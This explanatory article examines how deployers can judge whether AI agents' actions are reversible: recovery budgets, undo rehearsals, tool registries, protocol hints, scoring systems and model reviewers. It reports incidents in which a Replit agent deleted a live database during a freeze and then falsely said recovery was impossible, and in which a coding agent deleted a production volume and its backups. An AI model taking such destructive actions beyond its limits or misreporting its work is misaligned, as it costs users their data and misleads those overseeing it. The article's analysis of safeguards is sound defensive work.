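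A delayed effect is harder to notice. When someone schedules an encryption key for deletion at Amazon Web Services, the key stops working immediately, though the service can still restore it. Programs that need the key begin to fail, and their owners have up to 30 days to find out why and cancel the deletion. These failures do harm, but they also reveal the mistake. If the key kept working until the last day, there would be no interim harm, but probably no warning either. Even when the key is disabled immediately, the mistake can go unnoticed until it is too late if the key protects tax records that someone opens only once a year.

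A deployer who delays an agent's actions has to arrange for a person or software to check them before they take effect. Otherwise a mistaken e-mail goes out anyway, an hour later. The delay can also do harm, for example if a customer needed a quotation by noon.

### Who sets the limit

Software providers have already set some of these limits for their customers, but limits such as npm's 72 hours or Google's 7 days reflect general policy, not how quickly a particular office notices mistakes. Canonaco and colleagues refer to an "acceptable" budget without saying who has to accept it. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the principal does. But if an agent wrongly cancels a customer's order, the customer may spend an hour on the phone getting it reinstated, and the shop's own budget may not count that hour.

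A limit on each action also doesn't limit the total. An agent that places 200 orders a day, each costing up to 12 euros to undo, could create 2,400 euros of recovery costs in a day without exceeding a 12-euro limit per order. Small risks of a permanent mistake also accumulate. Shaik and Venkataraman calculate the chance that an agent avoids every irreversible state by multiplying its chances of avoiding one at each step. If the chance of a permanent mistake is one in a thousand per action, an agent that takes a thousand actions has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one. The budget should therefore also cap the total over a day or a month.

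A deployer can calculate part of the limit by measuring the agent's error rate and the time approvals take. Suppose approving an action costs 2 euros of someone's time, the agent makes a mistake once in a hundred actions, and the approver catches every mistake. Asking for approval is then worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than 200 euros, including the harm before the undo. If the approver catches only half the mistakes, the threshold rises to 400 euros.

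The calculation still depends on choices that no measurement can settle. Someone has to decide how large a loss a patient's failed booking is, whose losses count, and whether to accept a small chance of a very large loss because the average loss is low. Someone also has to pick the cut-off for systems such as POLAR, which rejects calls whose reversibility score is too low.

A chosen limit can still be precise. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a choice, and drivers can tell whether they are exceeding it. Similarly, a deployer might let an agent delete files alone if the service keeps them for 30 days, restoring them costs less than 20 euros, and the owner reviews the deletions every Friday. The facts then determine whether each deletion is allowed, but one of those facts is what the owner will do in the future. If the owner goes on leave for five weeks and nobody takes over the review,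 a file the agent deletes on the first day will be permanently gone before anyone reviews the deletion.

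## Checking that the undo works in practice

An office can also lose a file while its owner is at their desk and the undo window is still open. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of invoices and the owner asks for it back that afternoon. The office pays for a backup service, so in principle someone can reverse the deletion, but the owner may not be able to recover the folder today with the copies and permissions they have. The table gives five reasons why they might fail.

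| What goes wrong | Example | How to find out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody kept a copy | The backup runs at night, and the owner created the folder this morning | Look for the copy itself, not the backup schedule |
| The copy disappeared with the original | The backups are in a subfolder of the invoice folder | Check everything the call will delete |
| The person lacks authority | Only the head of IT can restore folders, and she is away until Monday | Check the permissions of whoever would run the restore |
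| Nobody knows the route | The backup service has a restore page that nobody in the office has opened | Ask the person responsible to show the steps |
| Nobody has tested the route | The backups open only with a password that the office lost last year | Restore a folder and open the files |

The planning definition that Faber and colleagues use can represent a missing copy or a missing permission, since both are facts about the starting state. It can't represent ignorance of how to undo an action, because an undo sequence counts if it exists, even if nobody knows it. But a deployer who lets an agent act alone relies on somebody to repair its mistakes, so a permission rule has to depend on what that person can do in practice. After two well-known incidents in which agents deleted databases, even the people involved were wrong at first about what they could repair.

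### A rollback that the agent called impossible

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent, which writes the code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

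The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and, by SaaStr's account, that it had destroyed every version of the database. Both statements were false. Replit had saved checkpoints, which are copies of a project at particular moments, and Lemkin got the data back. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes a Replit spokesperson as saying that "the agent hallucinated and told him it's not possible to restore".

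So a copy existed and Lemkin had the authority to restore it, but he didn't know how. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to the documentation on backups and rollback. The agent's statement about recovery was therefore a guess. Lemkin believed it at first, but he told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

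This mistake delayed a recovery. The opposite mistake would do more damage, because if an agent wrongly reports that a backup exists, the user may approve a deletion that nobody can undo. In either case, a deployer should look for the backup instead of asking the agent whether it exists.

After the incident, Replit gave the agent access to the documentation and separated the development database from the production database, which customers use. This made a repeat less likely but also changed how to undo one. In 2025, the documentation described one rollback for everything. Now, according to Replit, a rollback restores the development database only if the user selects it, and never restores the production database. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a separate procedure for restoring the production database, which reaches back 7 days on the Core plan and 28 days on Pro and Teams. To return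 the whole app to one moment, the user has to restore the production database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

Someone who had learned the 2025 procedure and never practised the new one could mistakenly run last week's code on today's database. A customer who moves from Pro to Core to save money has less time to undo any mistake the agent makes, and may not think about the agent when switching.

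### A deletion that only the hosting company could undo

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran its database on Railway, a cloud hosting service. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, but the volume belonged to the live system. Crane wrote that the deletion took about nine seconds and also removed "all volume-level backups".

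Early reports treated much of the data as permanently lost. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that the backups were on the same volume as the live data and that the newest usable copy was three months old. According to Jacobs, PocketOS was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Later statements from both companies contradict the claim of permanent loss. By Leib's account, Crane posted on Sunday 26 April that Railway had recovered the data. He said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper gave the same figure. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again with all its data. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*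 (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

The 30 minutes cover only the last stage of the recovery. Leib places the recovery on the day after the incident, but Crane's post of Saturday 25 April already described a 30-hour disruption. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, dates the deletion to Friday 24 April, which fits the post better. So PocketOS was without its data for more than 30 hours, while its customers did emergency work by hand.

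The data survived because Railway keeps "disaster backups" in another location, whether or not a customer has set up backups. PocketOS could not restore these itself. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion was R3, since recovery needed an outside process. Before Sunday, though, PocketOS had good reason to think it was R4, because Railway's first messages, according to Tom's Hardware, indicated that it could not recover the database.

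Other Railway customers asked for similar help and did not get it. In a support thread titled *URGENT*, from about a month before the PocketOS incident, a customer who had wiped a database by mistake hoped Railway had internal snapshots. The reply was that Railway kept none it could restore from in such a situation. After the PocketOS recovery, the customer docrocket-mad cited it and asked for the same check in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer had run a command that deleted all the tables inside a database but left the volume in place. The answer was that Railway's safeguards covered volume deletion, and that it could not reverse individual commands inside a database without backups the customer had set up.

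The two losses look alike to the owner because the bookings are gone in both cases, but deleting the whole volume turned out to be easier to undo than deleting only the tables on it. A gate that ranked deletions by how much they remove would put these two in the wrong order. A deployer who read about PocketOS and concluded that Railway recovers deleted databases would also be mistaken. As docrocket-mad wrote, Railway's article "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does".

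Whether a volume deletion could be undone depended on how it was requested. When a user deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the user could cancel in the meantime. The agent instead called Railway's API, the interface for programs, where until that week deletions took effect immediately. A careful engineer at PocketOS could have deleted a test volume on the website, restored it, and concluded that volume deletions were reversible, but that test would not have covered the API. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

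### Closing a tab in three browsers

Waghmare and Sufi's results for closed browser tabs also depended on the route. Their page had five kinds of text editor, which differed in how they saved drafts. They typed two sample drafts into each and tried to get the text back, either by reopening the closed tab or by visiting the address again. Session storage, in the second row below, is space that a browser sets aside for a single tab, whereas local storage is meant to remain after the tab closes.

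| How the editor saved the text | Reopened tab, Chromium 158 and Firefox 160 | Reopened tab, Safari 18.5 | Visited the address again, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Full text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Plain text box, session storage | Full text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Plain text box, local storage after every change | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Plain text box, local storage after the first edit only | Full text | First edit only | First edit only |
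| Editor with formatting, not saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In every row, the agent would make the same tool call to close a tab, but the effect ranges from losing nothing to losing the whole draft. When the page had saved only the first edit, Safari restored an incomplete draft. This may be worse than an empty box, because a user who sees familiar text may assume the undo worked.

In Chromium and Firefox, text that the page had saved after every change survived a browser restart with the same user profile, but nothing survived a restart with a separate profile. A developer might test recovery in their own browser, where it works, and then deploy an agent that starts with a fresh profile every time and so loses the saved text after a restart.

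Repeating each test gave the same result. The comparison does not show that Safari itself is at fault, because Waghmare and Sufi operated it through its normal desktop windows but automated the other two browsers without a visible window. They also didn't test pages that save drafts on a server, as many e-mail services do. They conclude that a deployer who wants to rate closing a tab R1 needs a verified way to restore the draft under the conditions in which the agent will work. Alternatively, the agent could copy the text into a file before closing the tab, so that the rating would no longer depend on the browser.

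### Deleting the original and the backup

The outcome of an action can also depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose a shared folder and an archive contain identical copies of a contract. An agent can delete either copy and restore it from the other.

| What exists before the call | Delete the contract | Delete the archive copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Reversible: copy it back from the archive | Reversible: copy the contract to the archive again |
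| Only the contract | Irreversible | Nothing to delete |
| Only the archive copy | Nothing to delete | Irreversible |

Deleting only the contract or only its archive copy is reversible, but nobody can reverse both deletions. Under the planning definition, "delete the contract" is reversible if the archive copy exists in every starting state in the set *S*. Deleting the archive copy takes the agent out of that set.

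A gate that rated both calls at the start of the task would let both through. It might record an undo for each, "copy from the archive" and "copy to the archive". If somebody ran these undos later, both would fail, because each needs the file that the other was supposed to restore.

The problem disappears if the gate rates every call in the state in which it will run. Suppose a task takes the system from state *s*₀ through *s*₁ and *s*₂ to *s*ₙ, and each action is exactly reversible from the state where it ran. Then undoing the last action restores the state before it, including any copies that existed then, so the undo for the previous action has what it needs, and so on back to *s*₀. This assumes nobody else changes anything in between, since Waghmare and Sufi showed that a rollback can destroy a colleague's later edits. In the contract example, the gate would stop the second deletion because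 no other copy is left.

To do this, the gate has to check whether another copy will still exist after the call, not only whether one exists when the call is made. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents recognise when not to act, includes a case in which the instructions were to archive one file and then delete everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash made the archive and then deleted it with everything else, because it was in the same folder. A copy existed just before the deletion, so checking only at that point would not have caught the problem.

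Two agents working at once can defeat even that check. If one is about to delete the contract and the other the archive copy, each may find that another copy will remain and go ahead. The software would have to lock both copies while it checks and deletes, as a database does when two customers try to buy the last seat on a flight.

### What a deployer needs before relying on an undo

An agent's software can make a copy immediately before the action instead of relying on last night's backup. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a deployer who wants a lower rating on this basis must declare what the software will save, how someone can restore it, and how long the copy will last. The software must confirm before the call that it has made the copy, and the log must refer to the copy. The classifier checks only the declaration and the confirmation, so it would accept a copy that was incomplete or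 unreadable.

Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, speaking to IT Brew, recommends leaving critical changes to a fixed script that also writes an "undo file". The file contains either the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. The file also helps when nobody knows how to reverse a change, because whoever finds it can see what to do.

The copy also has to be somewhere that the same mistake can't reach. Suppose a disk has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the original and the copy are on separate disks that fail independently, the chance of losing both that year is about 1 in 10,000. If they are on the same disk, the chance is 1 in 100, the same as with no copy.

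Agents require a second kind of separation, because one access token may control both disks. Abdelwahab says that the token in the PocketOS incident gave access to the whole account, although Railway offers tokens limited to a single project. A deployer could give the agent a token that can create backups but not delete them. A confused agent might still fill the storage with useless copies, but it couldn't delete a backup that somebody needs.

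Finally, someone has to have run the restore. A useful rehearsal follows the same path as a real mistake:

1. Delete a sample using the agent's own tool and credentials.
2. Ask the person who would handle a real incident to restore it, using only their normal permissions.
3. Compare the result with the original, and open it in the program that uses it.
4. Record how long this took and how much recent work was missing.

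Using the agent's credentials in step 1 would have revealed the difference between Railway's website and its API. Lemkin would have learned from step 2 where the rollback was before he needed it.

Repeating the same rehearsal adds little, since software usually behaves the same way under the same conditions. The Git undo that lost the merge markers in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments would have passed repeated tests on ordinary saves. Varying the conditions is more informative, for example by restoring a file that someone has open or a database that is much larger than usual. The deployer also has to repeat the rehearsal when the service changes, as Replit's did.

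Rehearsals take time, but a deployer needs them mainly for actions that change something and that the agent may take without approval. Only 31 of the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry have a basic rating of R1, and a typical deployment would use a fraction of those.

### How well undo systems for agents have worked

Several research systems now try to undo agents' actions automatically. One is STRATUS, whose agents repair faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), it divides a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint before each. Its Undo Agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, with the latest on top. After each transaction, the software uses a single severity score to decide whether to keep the changes or revert them. STRATUS aims for "transactional non-regression", meaning that a failed repair should not leave the service worse than before.

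Non-regression is weaker than reversibility. Suppose an agent frees disk space on a struggling server by deleting old backups. The server recovers, the severity score falls, and the software keeps the change. The repair succeeded by that score, but nobody can restore the backups. The stack has the same limit as the undo records in the contract example, because an entry helps only if whatever it needs still exists.

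Most of the evidence for such systems comes from test environments. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists rollback among the practices that make agent applications reliable, but the evidence it found for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. It found one study of agent applications in real use.

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can itself cause harm, and Ding and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The agent may repeat an action, such as paying a supplier, because its restored memory has no record of it. It may also regain a permission that was meant to lapse, such as a manager's approval for one purchase. ACRFence, a system designed to prevent this, keeps a separate log of irreversible effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this works only if someone has correctly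 identified which effects are irreversible. Another system, Planarian, saves local files and records a compensating action for each remote change, so it works only if those actions exist and succeed.

Ding and colleagues found that 27 of the 435 works in their survey dealt with rollback and that none measured recovery. They recommend borrowing measures that database engineers use, including how often recovery succeeds, how long it takes and how much recent work is lost. They also propose introducing faults, such as corrupted records and half-finished writes, to see what a system can recover from. By these measures, PocketOS recovered successfully after more than 30 hours without data and, if Railway is right, lost no records.

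One experiment did measure whether an undo worked, for a different kind of change. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) concerns software that improves an agent by rewriting its system prompt, the agent's standing instructions. Because the agent's answers vary from run to run, the experimenters first ran the unchanged agent several times. Three runs of the original scored 0.950, 0.950 and 0.975 for agreement with each other. After they changed the prompt and then restored the old one from a saved copy, the agent matched the original about as closely as the original runs had matched each other.

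They then hid the old prompt and asked the software to write an undo without it. The three prompts it produced did not restore the original behaviour, and agreement was about 0.16 lower than with the saved copy. The evidence is limited because the three prompts were close rewrites of one another and the experimenters used different tasks for the two comparisons. Still, it suggests that a deployer without a saved copy shouldn't count on a model to reconstruct one. Even with a copy, the undo changed only the agent's later behaviour, and people still had the answers it had already given them under the changed prompt.

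## Labelling actions, and whether assessors agree

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon, too many for anyone to test an undo before each one. The gate therefore needs a label for every call, such as R1 or "irreversible", before the client runs it. The label can come from at least five sources.

| Source of the label | What the label can take into account | Example |
|---|---|---|
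| The tool's author | The tool in general | A hint that the tool only reads data |
| A registry | The tool in general, as a reviewer understands it | An entry that rates a deletion tool R4 |
| Rules on the arguments | The tool and the text of the call | A lower class for a file edit in preview mode |
| A score | Which other tools could reverse the call at that moment | 0.855 out of 1 |
| A model | Anything the model can read | A second language model that opens a script before the agent runs it |

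People can inspect and correct a hint or registry entry before the call, but whoever wrote it did so without seeing the call. A model can look at the actual files, but the call goes ahead before anyone has checked its answer.

### Hints from the tool's author

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format that lets one company's agent use another company's tools. A program that offers tools in this format is called a server. Since March 2025, tool authors have been able to attach hints about what their tools do. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists four hints relevant to permission, each with a default that applies if the author leaves it blank.

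| Hint | What "yes" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't change anything | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things as well as add them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems, such as websites | Yes |

The defaults are cautious. If the author sets no hints, a client should assume that the tool may make changes, including destructive ones, and interact with external entities. But an author who wants a tool to run without approval prompts can mark it read-only even if it isn't. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that hints may not describe a tool faithfully, and that clients should never base decisions on hints from servers they don't trust.

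Even an honest hint doesn't establish whether anyone can undo the action. "Destructive" separates deleting and overwriting from adding, which is a different distinction:

| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Only adds something | Add a line to a private to-do list | Post a customer's address on a public page |
| Deletes or overwrites something | Overwrite a file that has a version history | Delete the only copy of a photograph |

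Waghmare and Sufi point out that the hints don't identify the action that would reverse the call, who has the authority to take it, what it would cost, or how long it stays available. The hints also describe the tool as a whole, so a tool that can either preview an edit or make it gets one set of hints for both.

To compare the hints with their own scale, Waghmare and Sufi converted them into classes with four rules, applied in order:

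1. A read-only tool is R0.
2. Any other open-world tool is R4.
3. Any remaining tool that isn't destructive is R1.
4. Any remaining destructive tool is R3.

The rules apply in order, so a tool that fetches web pages and has a read-only hint gets R0 under the first rule and the second never applies, even though a web request can leak data. No combination of hints produces R2, because none of them concerns compensation.

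### A registry, and rules for the arguments

In a registry, someone other than the tool's author classifies each tool. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. It rates 333 of them R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 (21.5 per cent) R4, or "irreversible". Each entry is a draft and gives a reason for its class.

An entry starts with the class for the broadest thing the tool can do, and that class stands unless a rule on the arguments lowers it. Waghmare and Sufi tested 738 combinations of rules and arguments, and the software assigned the expected class every time. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the test shows only that the software applies the rules as written. If a rule wrongly treats a database command as harmless, the software will misclassify that command and still pass the test.

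For 481 of the tools, Waghmare and Sufi also found hints that they could verify. The converted hints gave the same class as the registry for 363 tools and a different class for 118, which was higher in 85 cases. Many differences have no effect on a gate, since it prompts for approval whether a call is R3 or R4. It matters more whether the two labels fall on the same side of the approval line, which in their software lies between R1 and R2.

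| | Hints would let the call through | Hints would require approval |
|---|---|---|
| Registry would let the call through | 290 | 41 |
| Registry would require approval | 20 | 130 |

The two sources therefore lead to the same decision for 420 of the 481 tools, or 87 per cent. Agreement is much lower for R1, the class that lets an agent change something without approval. Hints were available for 28 of the registry's R1 tools, and following them would have stopped 19 of these.

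The comparison can't show which source is right, because Waghmare and Sufi ran only a few of the tools to check what those tools do. They describe the 61 cases as policy differences. In 20 of those cases, a deployer who switched from the registry to the hints would remove a prompt, but it is unknown whether that prompt was necessary.

### A score set by the weakest step

*POLAR* replaces the classes with a number from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the domain, such as airline bookings, first writes down how each tool that changes something relates to the others. Each of the five possible relations sets the score of one step. In the table, *w* is the person's confidence in the relation, also from 0 to 1.

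| What the person has recorded | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
| The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for it, with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The tool uses something up permanently | 0 |
| The tool affects something outside the system | 0 |

When the agent proposes one or more calls, the software works backwards from the last one and looks for a tool that would reverse each. The undo sequence *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, min(φ(*u*₁), …, φ(*u*ₙ)), where φ(*u*) is the score of one step. The software refuses the calls if this score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence.

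Suppose the agent wants to change a seat, which it can reverse exactly (*w* = 0.95), and then cancel a meal, which it can reorder at a slightly higher price (*w* = 0.9, loss = 0.05). The second step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855. The sequence takes the lower of the two scores, 0.855, which is high enough for the software to allow both calls. If the agent also wants to send a message to the caterer, that step scores 0 and so does the whole sequence.

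A weakest-step rule prevents many harmless steps from masking one permanent mistake, but it doesn't account for small losses adding up. Ten meal changes at 0.855 get the same score as one, though the passenger pays the price difference ten times. A deployer would still need the recovery budget's cap on total recovery costs.

The score also varies less than its scale from 0 to 1 suggests. Among 979 undo sequences that the software approved, *POLAR* reports only four values: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. The threshold of 0.80 is just below the lowest. Raising it to 0.82 would have rejected 11 per cent of these sequences, and raising it to 0.90 would have rejected 32 per cent. In a separate log of proposed calls in the airline tasks, 37 per cent of decisions had at least one option that met a threshold of 0.80, but only 18 per cent had one that met 0.85. So a person's choice between a loss of 0.05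 and 0.10 can decide whether the agent may act.

*POLAR* tested six models on the airline, retail and telecoms customer service tasks in tau-squared-bench. The average task score (which it calls reward) rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on the airline tasks. The larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the retail tasks, where the software blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered items because a return has an effect outside the system. Shoppers often want to return things, so many of these blocks may have been mistakes.

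One variant casts doubt on whether the score caused the airline gains. It kept only the first relation in the table, and since the airline list contained no exact reversals, the software refused almost every change. Qwen3-8B's reward rose by 0.087 with this variant, compared with 0.080 with the full set of relations. The two figures come from separate runs, and the difference is well within the margin of error. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from making changes. The rewards also don't measure how much harm the software prevented.

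### A label set by the weakest class

Amazon's L3M bases its label on what a tool's code can do. Eisenach and colleagues sort effects into types, such as writing files or sending web requests, and give each type an undo ceiling, the strongest kind of undo it allows. A tool gets the weakest ceiling among the types of effect its code can have. If a tool can both save a report and send it to a website, its ceiling is "irreversible", because nobody can undo the sending. Even a call that only saves a report gets that ceiling, because L3M sets one ceiling for the whole tool.

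An author may declare an L3M tool less reversible than its code implies, but not more reversible, which addresses the main weakness of the Model Context Protocol's hints. If any tool breaks this rule, the system will not start at all. However, this limit is only as reliable as the reversibility ratings of the effect types, which are written by people.

L3M's exemption for approved destinations makes the final label ambiguous. "Tame" can mean that the system can undo the call or that a person approved its reach beforehand, and a user who sees the label can't tell which.

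### Labels from a model

The text of a call doesn't always determine its effect. Cursor, which makes the coding agent in the PocketOS incident, gives the example of the command "python script.py", which runs whatever program the file contains and so could print a greeting or delete a folder. Cursor therefore uses a small model that can open the file and search the workspace before deciding whether to block the command. If it blocks the command, it sends the agent an explanation so the agent can try something else without prompting the user.

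Anthropic has a similar feature called auto mode, in which the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each action against a set of criteria before it runs. The stated aim is to catch dangerous actions that the user didn't intend, which is different from checking reversibility. Deleting an old backup may be irreversible but intended, and a harmful change to a settings file may be easy to reverse.

In L3M, a reviewer model labels a call "safe" or "wild" if the system can neither undo it nor limit it in advance. The agent can keep the call, withdraw it or choose another method. If the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a further exchange, L3M shows the call to a person. A call also counts as "wild" if the verdict is missing or the system can't reach the reviewer. Eisenach and colleagues warn that the reviewer can still be wrong, for instance because the agent's explanation leaves out what private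 data a request contains.

A model can use facts that no registry could list when it labels an action, but its labels are harder to audit. Someone who disagrees with a registry entry can read the reason, change the entry and know that the next call will get the new class. Correcting a model's judgement means rewriting its instructions and testing whether its other answers have changed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also advise against leaving this decision to an AI system.

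### One reviewer and one registry

If reversibility were well defined in the third sense, two people who labelled the same tools separately would mostly choose the same classes. Waghmare and Sufi planned an experiment with three people but didn't carry it out. Instead, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools from their registry. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool and about 34 from each of the other classes.

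Sufi explained the first nine ratings individually, and one of those followed a suggestion from an AI system. For another 139 tools, the AI system proposed ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. He left two payment tools unrated because there wasn't enough evidence about how they work.

| Registry's class | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
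| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The ratings matched the registry for 75 of the 148 tools, or 51 per cent. Most matches were at the two ends of the scale, where a tool changes nothing or has a plainly permanent effect. Matches were rare in the middle, and the review confirmed only one of the 31 tools rated R1 by the registry. An agent could use all 31 without approval under the registry, but would need approval for 30 of them under the reviewed ratings.

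Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders see the change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. The rule should settle the first two. Somebody who assumes that a colleague will open an edited file can't rate the edit R1, however good the backup is. Other differences were mistakes. The AI system proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

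The 51 per cent measures how often the registry and the review agree, not how accurate either is. There is no set of correct answers to check them against, so when they differ, either could be wrong. The figure also depends on the sample, which deliberately included many tools from the small middle classes. If the agreement rate in each class applied to the whole registry, in which 62 per cent of the tools are R0, the overall agreement rate would be about 74 per cent.

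It also doesn't measure independent agreement. The reviewer had helped write the paper, an AI system proposed nearly all the ratings, and AI systems had also helped draft the registry. Some matches may therefore reflect tendencies these AI systems share. Approving ratings in batches also makes it easy for the reviewer to accept a plausible suggestion they wouldn't have thought of alone.

An independent study would also have to allow for luck. Suppose two people label tools at random, but each uses the five classes in the registry's proportions. They would agree on about 44 per cent of the tools, mainly because both would choose R0 so often. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

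κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two people agreed on 72 per cent of the tools, kappa would be (0.72 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Waghmare and Sufi don't report kappa for their review because it assumes independent ratings. For a proper study, they recommend that raters use the same rule for which effects count, have enough evidence about each tool, and submit their ratings before discussing them.

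### How many calls are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a much lower figure than the registry's 21.5 per cent. Claude labelled a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's API, and 0.8 per cent, about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible.

The two figures are compatible because the registry figure is a share of tools and Anthropic's is a share of calls. Suppose two of an agent's ten tools are irreversible, or 20 per cent. If the agent makes 248 calls to the other eight during a task and then uses an irreversible tool to send two e-mails, 0.8 per cent of its calls are irreversible. The share of tools is more useful to a deployer who wants to know how many tools need a careful rating, while the share of calls is better for estimating how often people will have to approve something.

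A small share of calls can still affect many tasks. If irreversible calls occurred at random at a rate of 0.8 per cent, a task with 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. In practice, they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, so many tasks would include none and some would include dozens. Anthropic can't link the calls in its sample into complete sessions, so it can't tell how many tasks include an irreversible call.

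That limitation also affects the labels. Claude could read the instructions and the conversation before a call, but not what happened afterwards or in the customer's other systems. Deleting a file may look reversible if the conversation mentions a backup, even if an earlier session destroyed that backup. A call that seems to send a payment may be part of a test. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades Claude orders take place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

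The article gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action and leaves the precise definitions to a technical appendix. The example fits Waghmare and Sufi's view of email, but Zhai and colleagues treat a sent message as compensable. The share of actions counted as irreversible would be lower under Zhai and colleagues' definition, and probably much higher if every web request that passes information to an outsider counted.

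Labelling errors matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. If 0.3 per cent of calls were irreversible, and Claude found all of them but also mislabelled one reversible call in 200, the measured share would be about 0.8 per cent, and most of the calls labelled irreversible would be reversible. If Claude instead missed half of the irreversible calls and never mislabelled a reversible one, a measured share of 0.8 per cent would mean a true share of 1.6 per cent. Anthropic checked its labels against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff couldn't read customers' calls.

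The sample also covers only one company's models, from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Coding agents read and edit many local files, so their calls are probably irreversible less often than those of an agent that deals with the public.

### Six calls under two sets of choices

This illustrative example keeps the facts the same to show the effect of a deployer's choices. An office manager asks an agent to prepare a training morning for 20 colleagues, led by a trainer from another company. All the files are in the manager's private folder. Two deployers make different choices, then label the agent's calls on the R0 to R4 scale.

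| Choice | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| What has to come back | The file or calendar entry | The file or entry, and any plans people changed because of it |
| Who may carry out the undo | Anyone in the company | Only the office manager |
| What counts as disclosure | Delivering content to someone outside the company | Delivering content to anyone except the manager |
| Recovery budget | Three hours of work | 30 minutes of work |
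| Shortest acceptable undo window | 7 days | 30 days |

Both deployers rate a call R3 if undoing it would exceed the budget, and both treat an undo window that is too short as if there were no undo.

| Call | Facts | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of participants | Nothing changes | R0 | R0 |
| Overwrite the budget spreadsheet | The IT department, but not the manager, can restore the old version for 90 days, in ten minutes | R1 | R3 |
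| Delete last year's timetable | The manager can restore it from the recycle bin for 14 days | R1 | R4 |
| Move the session from nine to ten o'clock | The calendar notifies the colleagues, who may then move dentist's appointments | R1 | R4 |
| Merge 40 handouts into one document | The manager can split it again in two hours, but the page breaks will differ | R2 | R3 |
| Email the programme to the trainer | The trainer works for another company | R4 | R4 |

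Four of the six labels change, and three of those changes affect whether a call needs approval. A gate that requires approval for R2 and above would prompt the manager to approve two calls under A's choices and five under B's.

Each of B's choices would change one of A's labels on its own. If deployer A adopted only B's undo window, the timetable would move to R4. Adopting only B's budget would move the handouts to R3, and adopting only B's view of who may undo an action would move the spreadsheet to R3. The calendar change would move to R3 if A required an undo to restore people's plans, and to R4 if A counted notifying colleagues as disclosure. A deployer who started with B's choices and wanted the agent to move meetings without asking would therefore have to relax both the restoration requirement and the disclosure rule.

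The six calls were picked to show the effect of each choice, so the proportion of labels that changed can't be generalised to office work. If one assessor worked from A's choices and another from B's, they would agree on only two of the six labels, even if neither made a mistake. If both worked from B's, they could still disagree, for example because one of them didn't know that the recycle bin empties after 14 days. Assessors in an agreement study should therefore record the facts they relied on as well as the label, so that a disagreement caused by a missing fact isn't blamed on a vague definition.

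## Is reversibility easier to define than necessary privilege?

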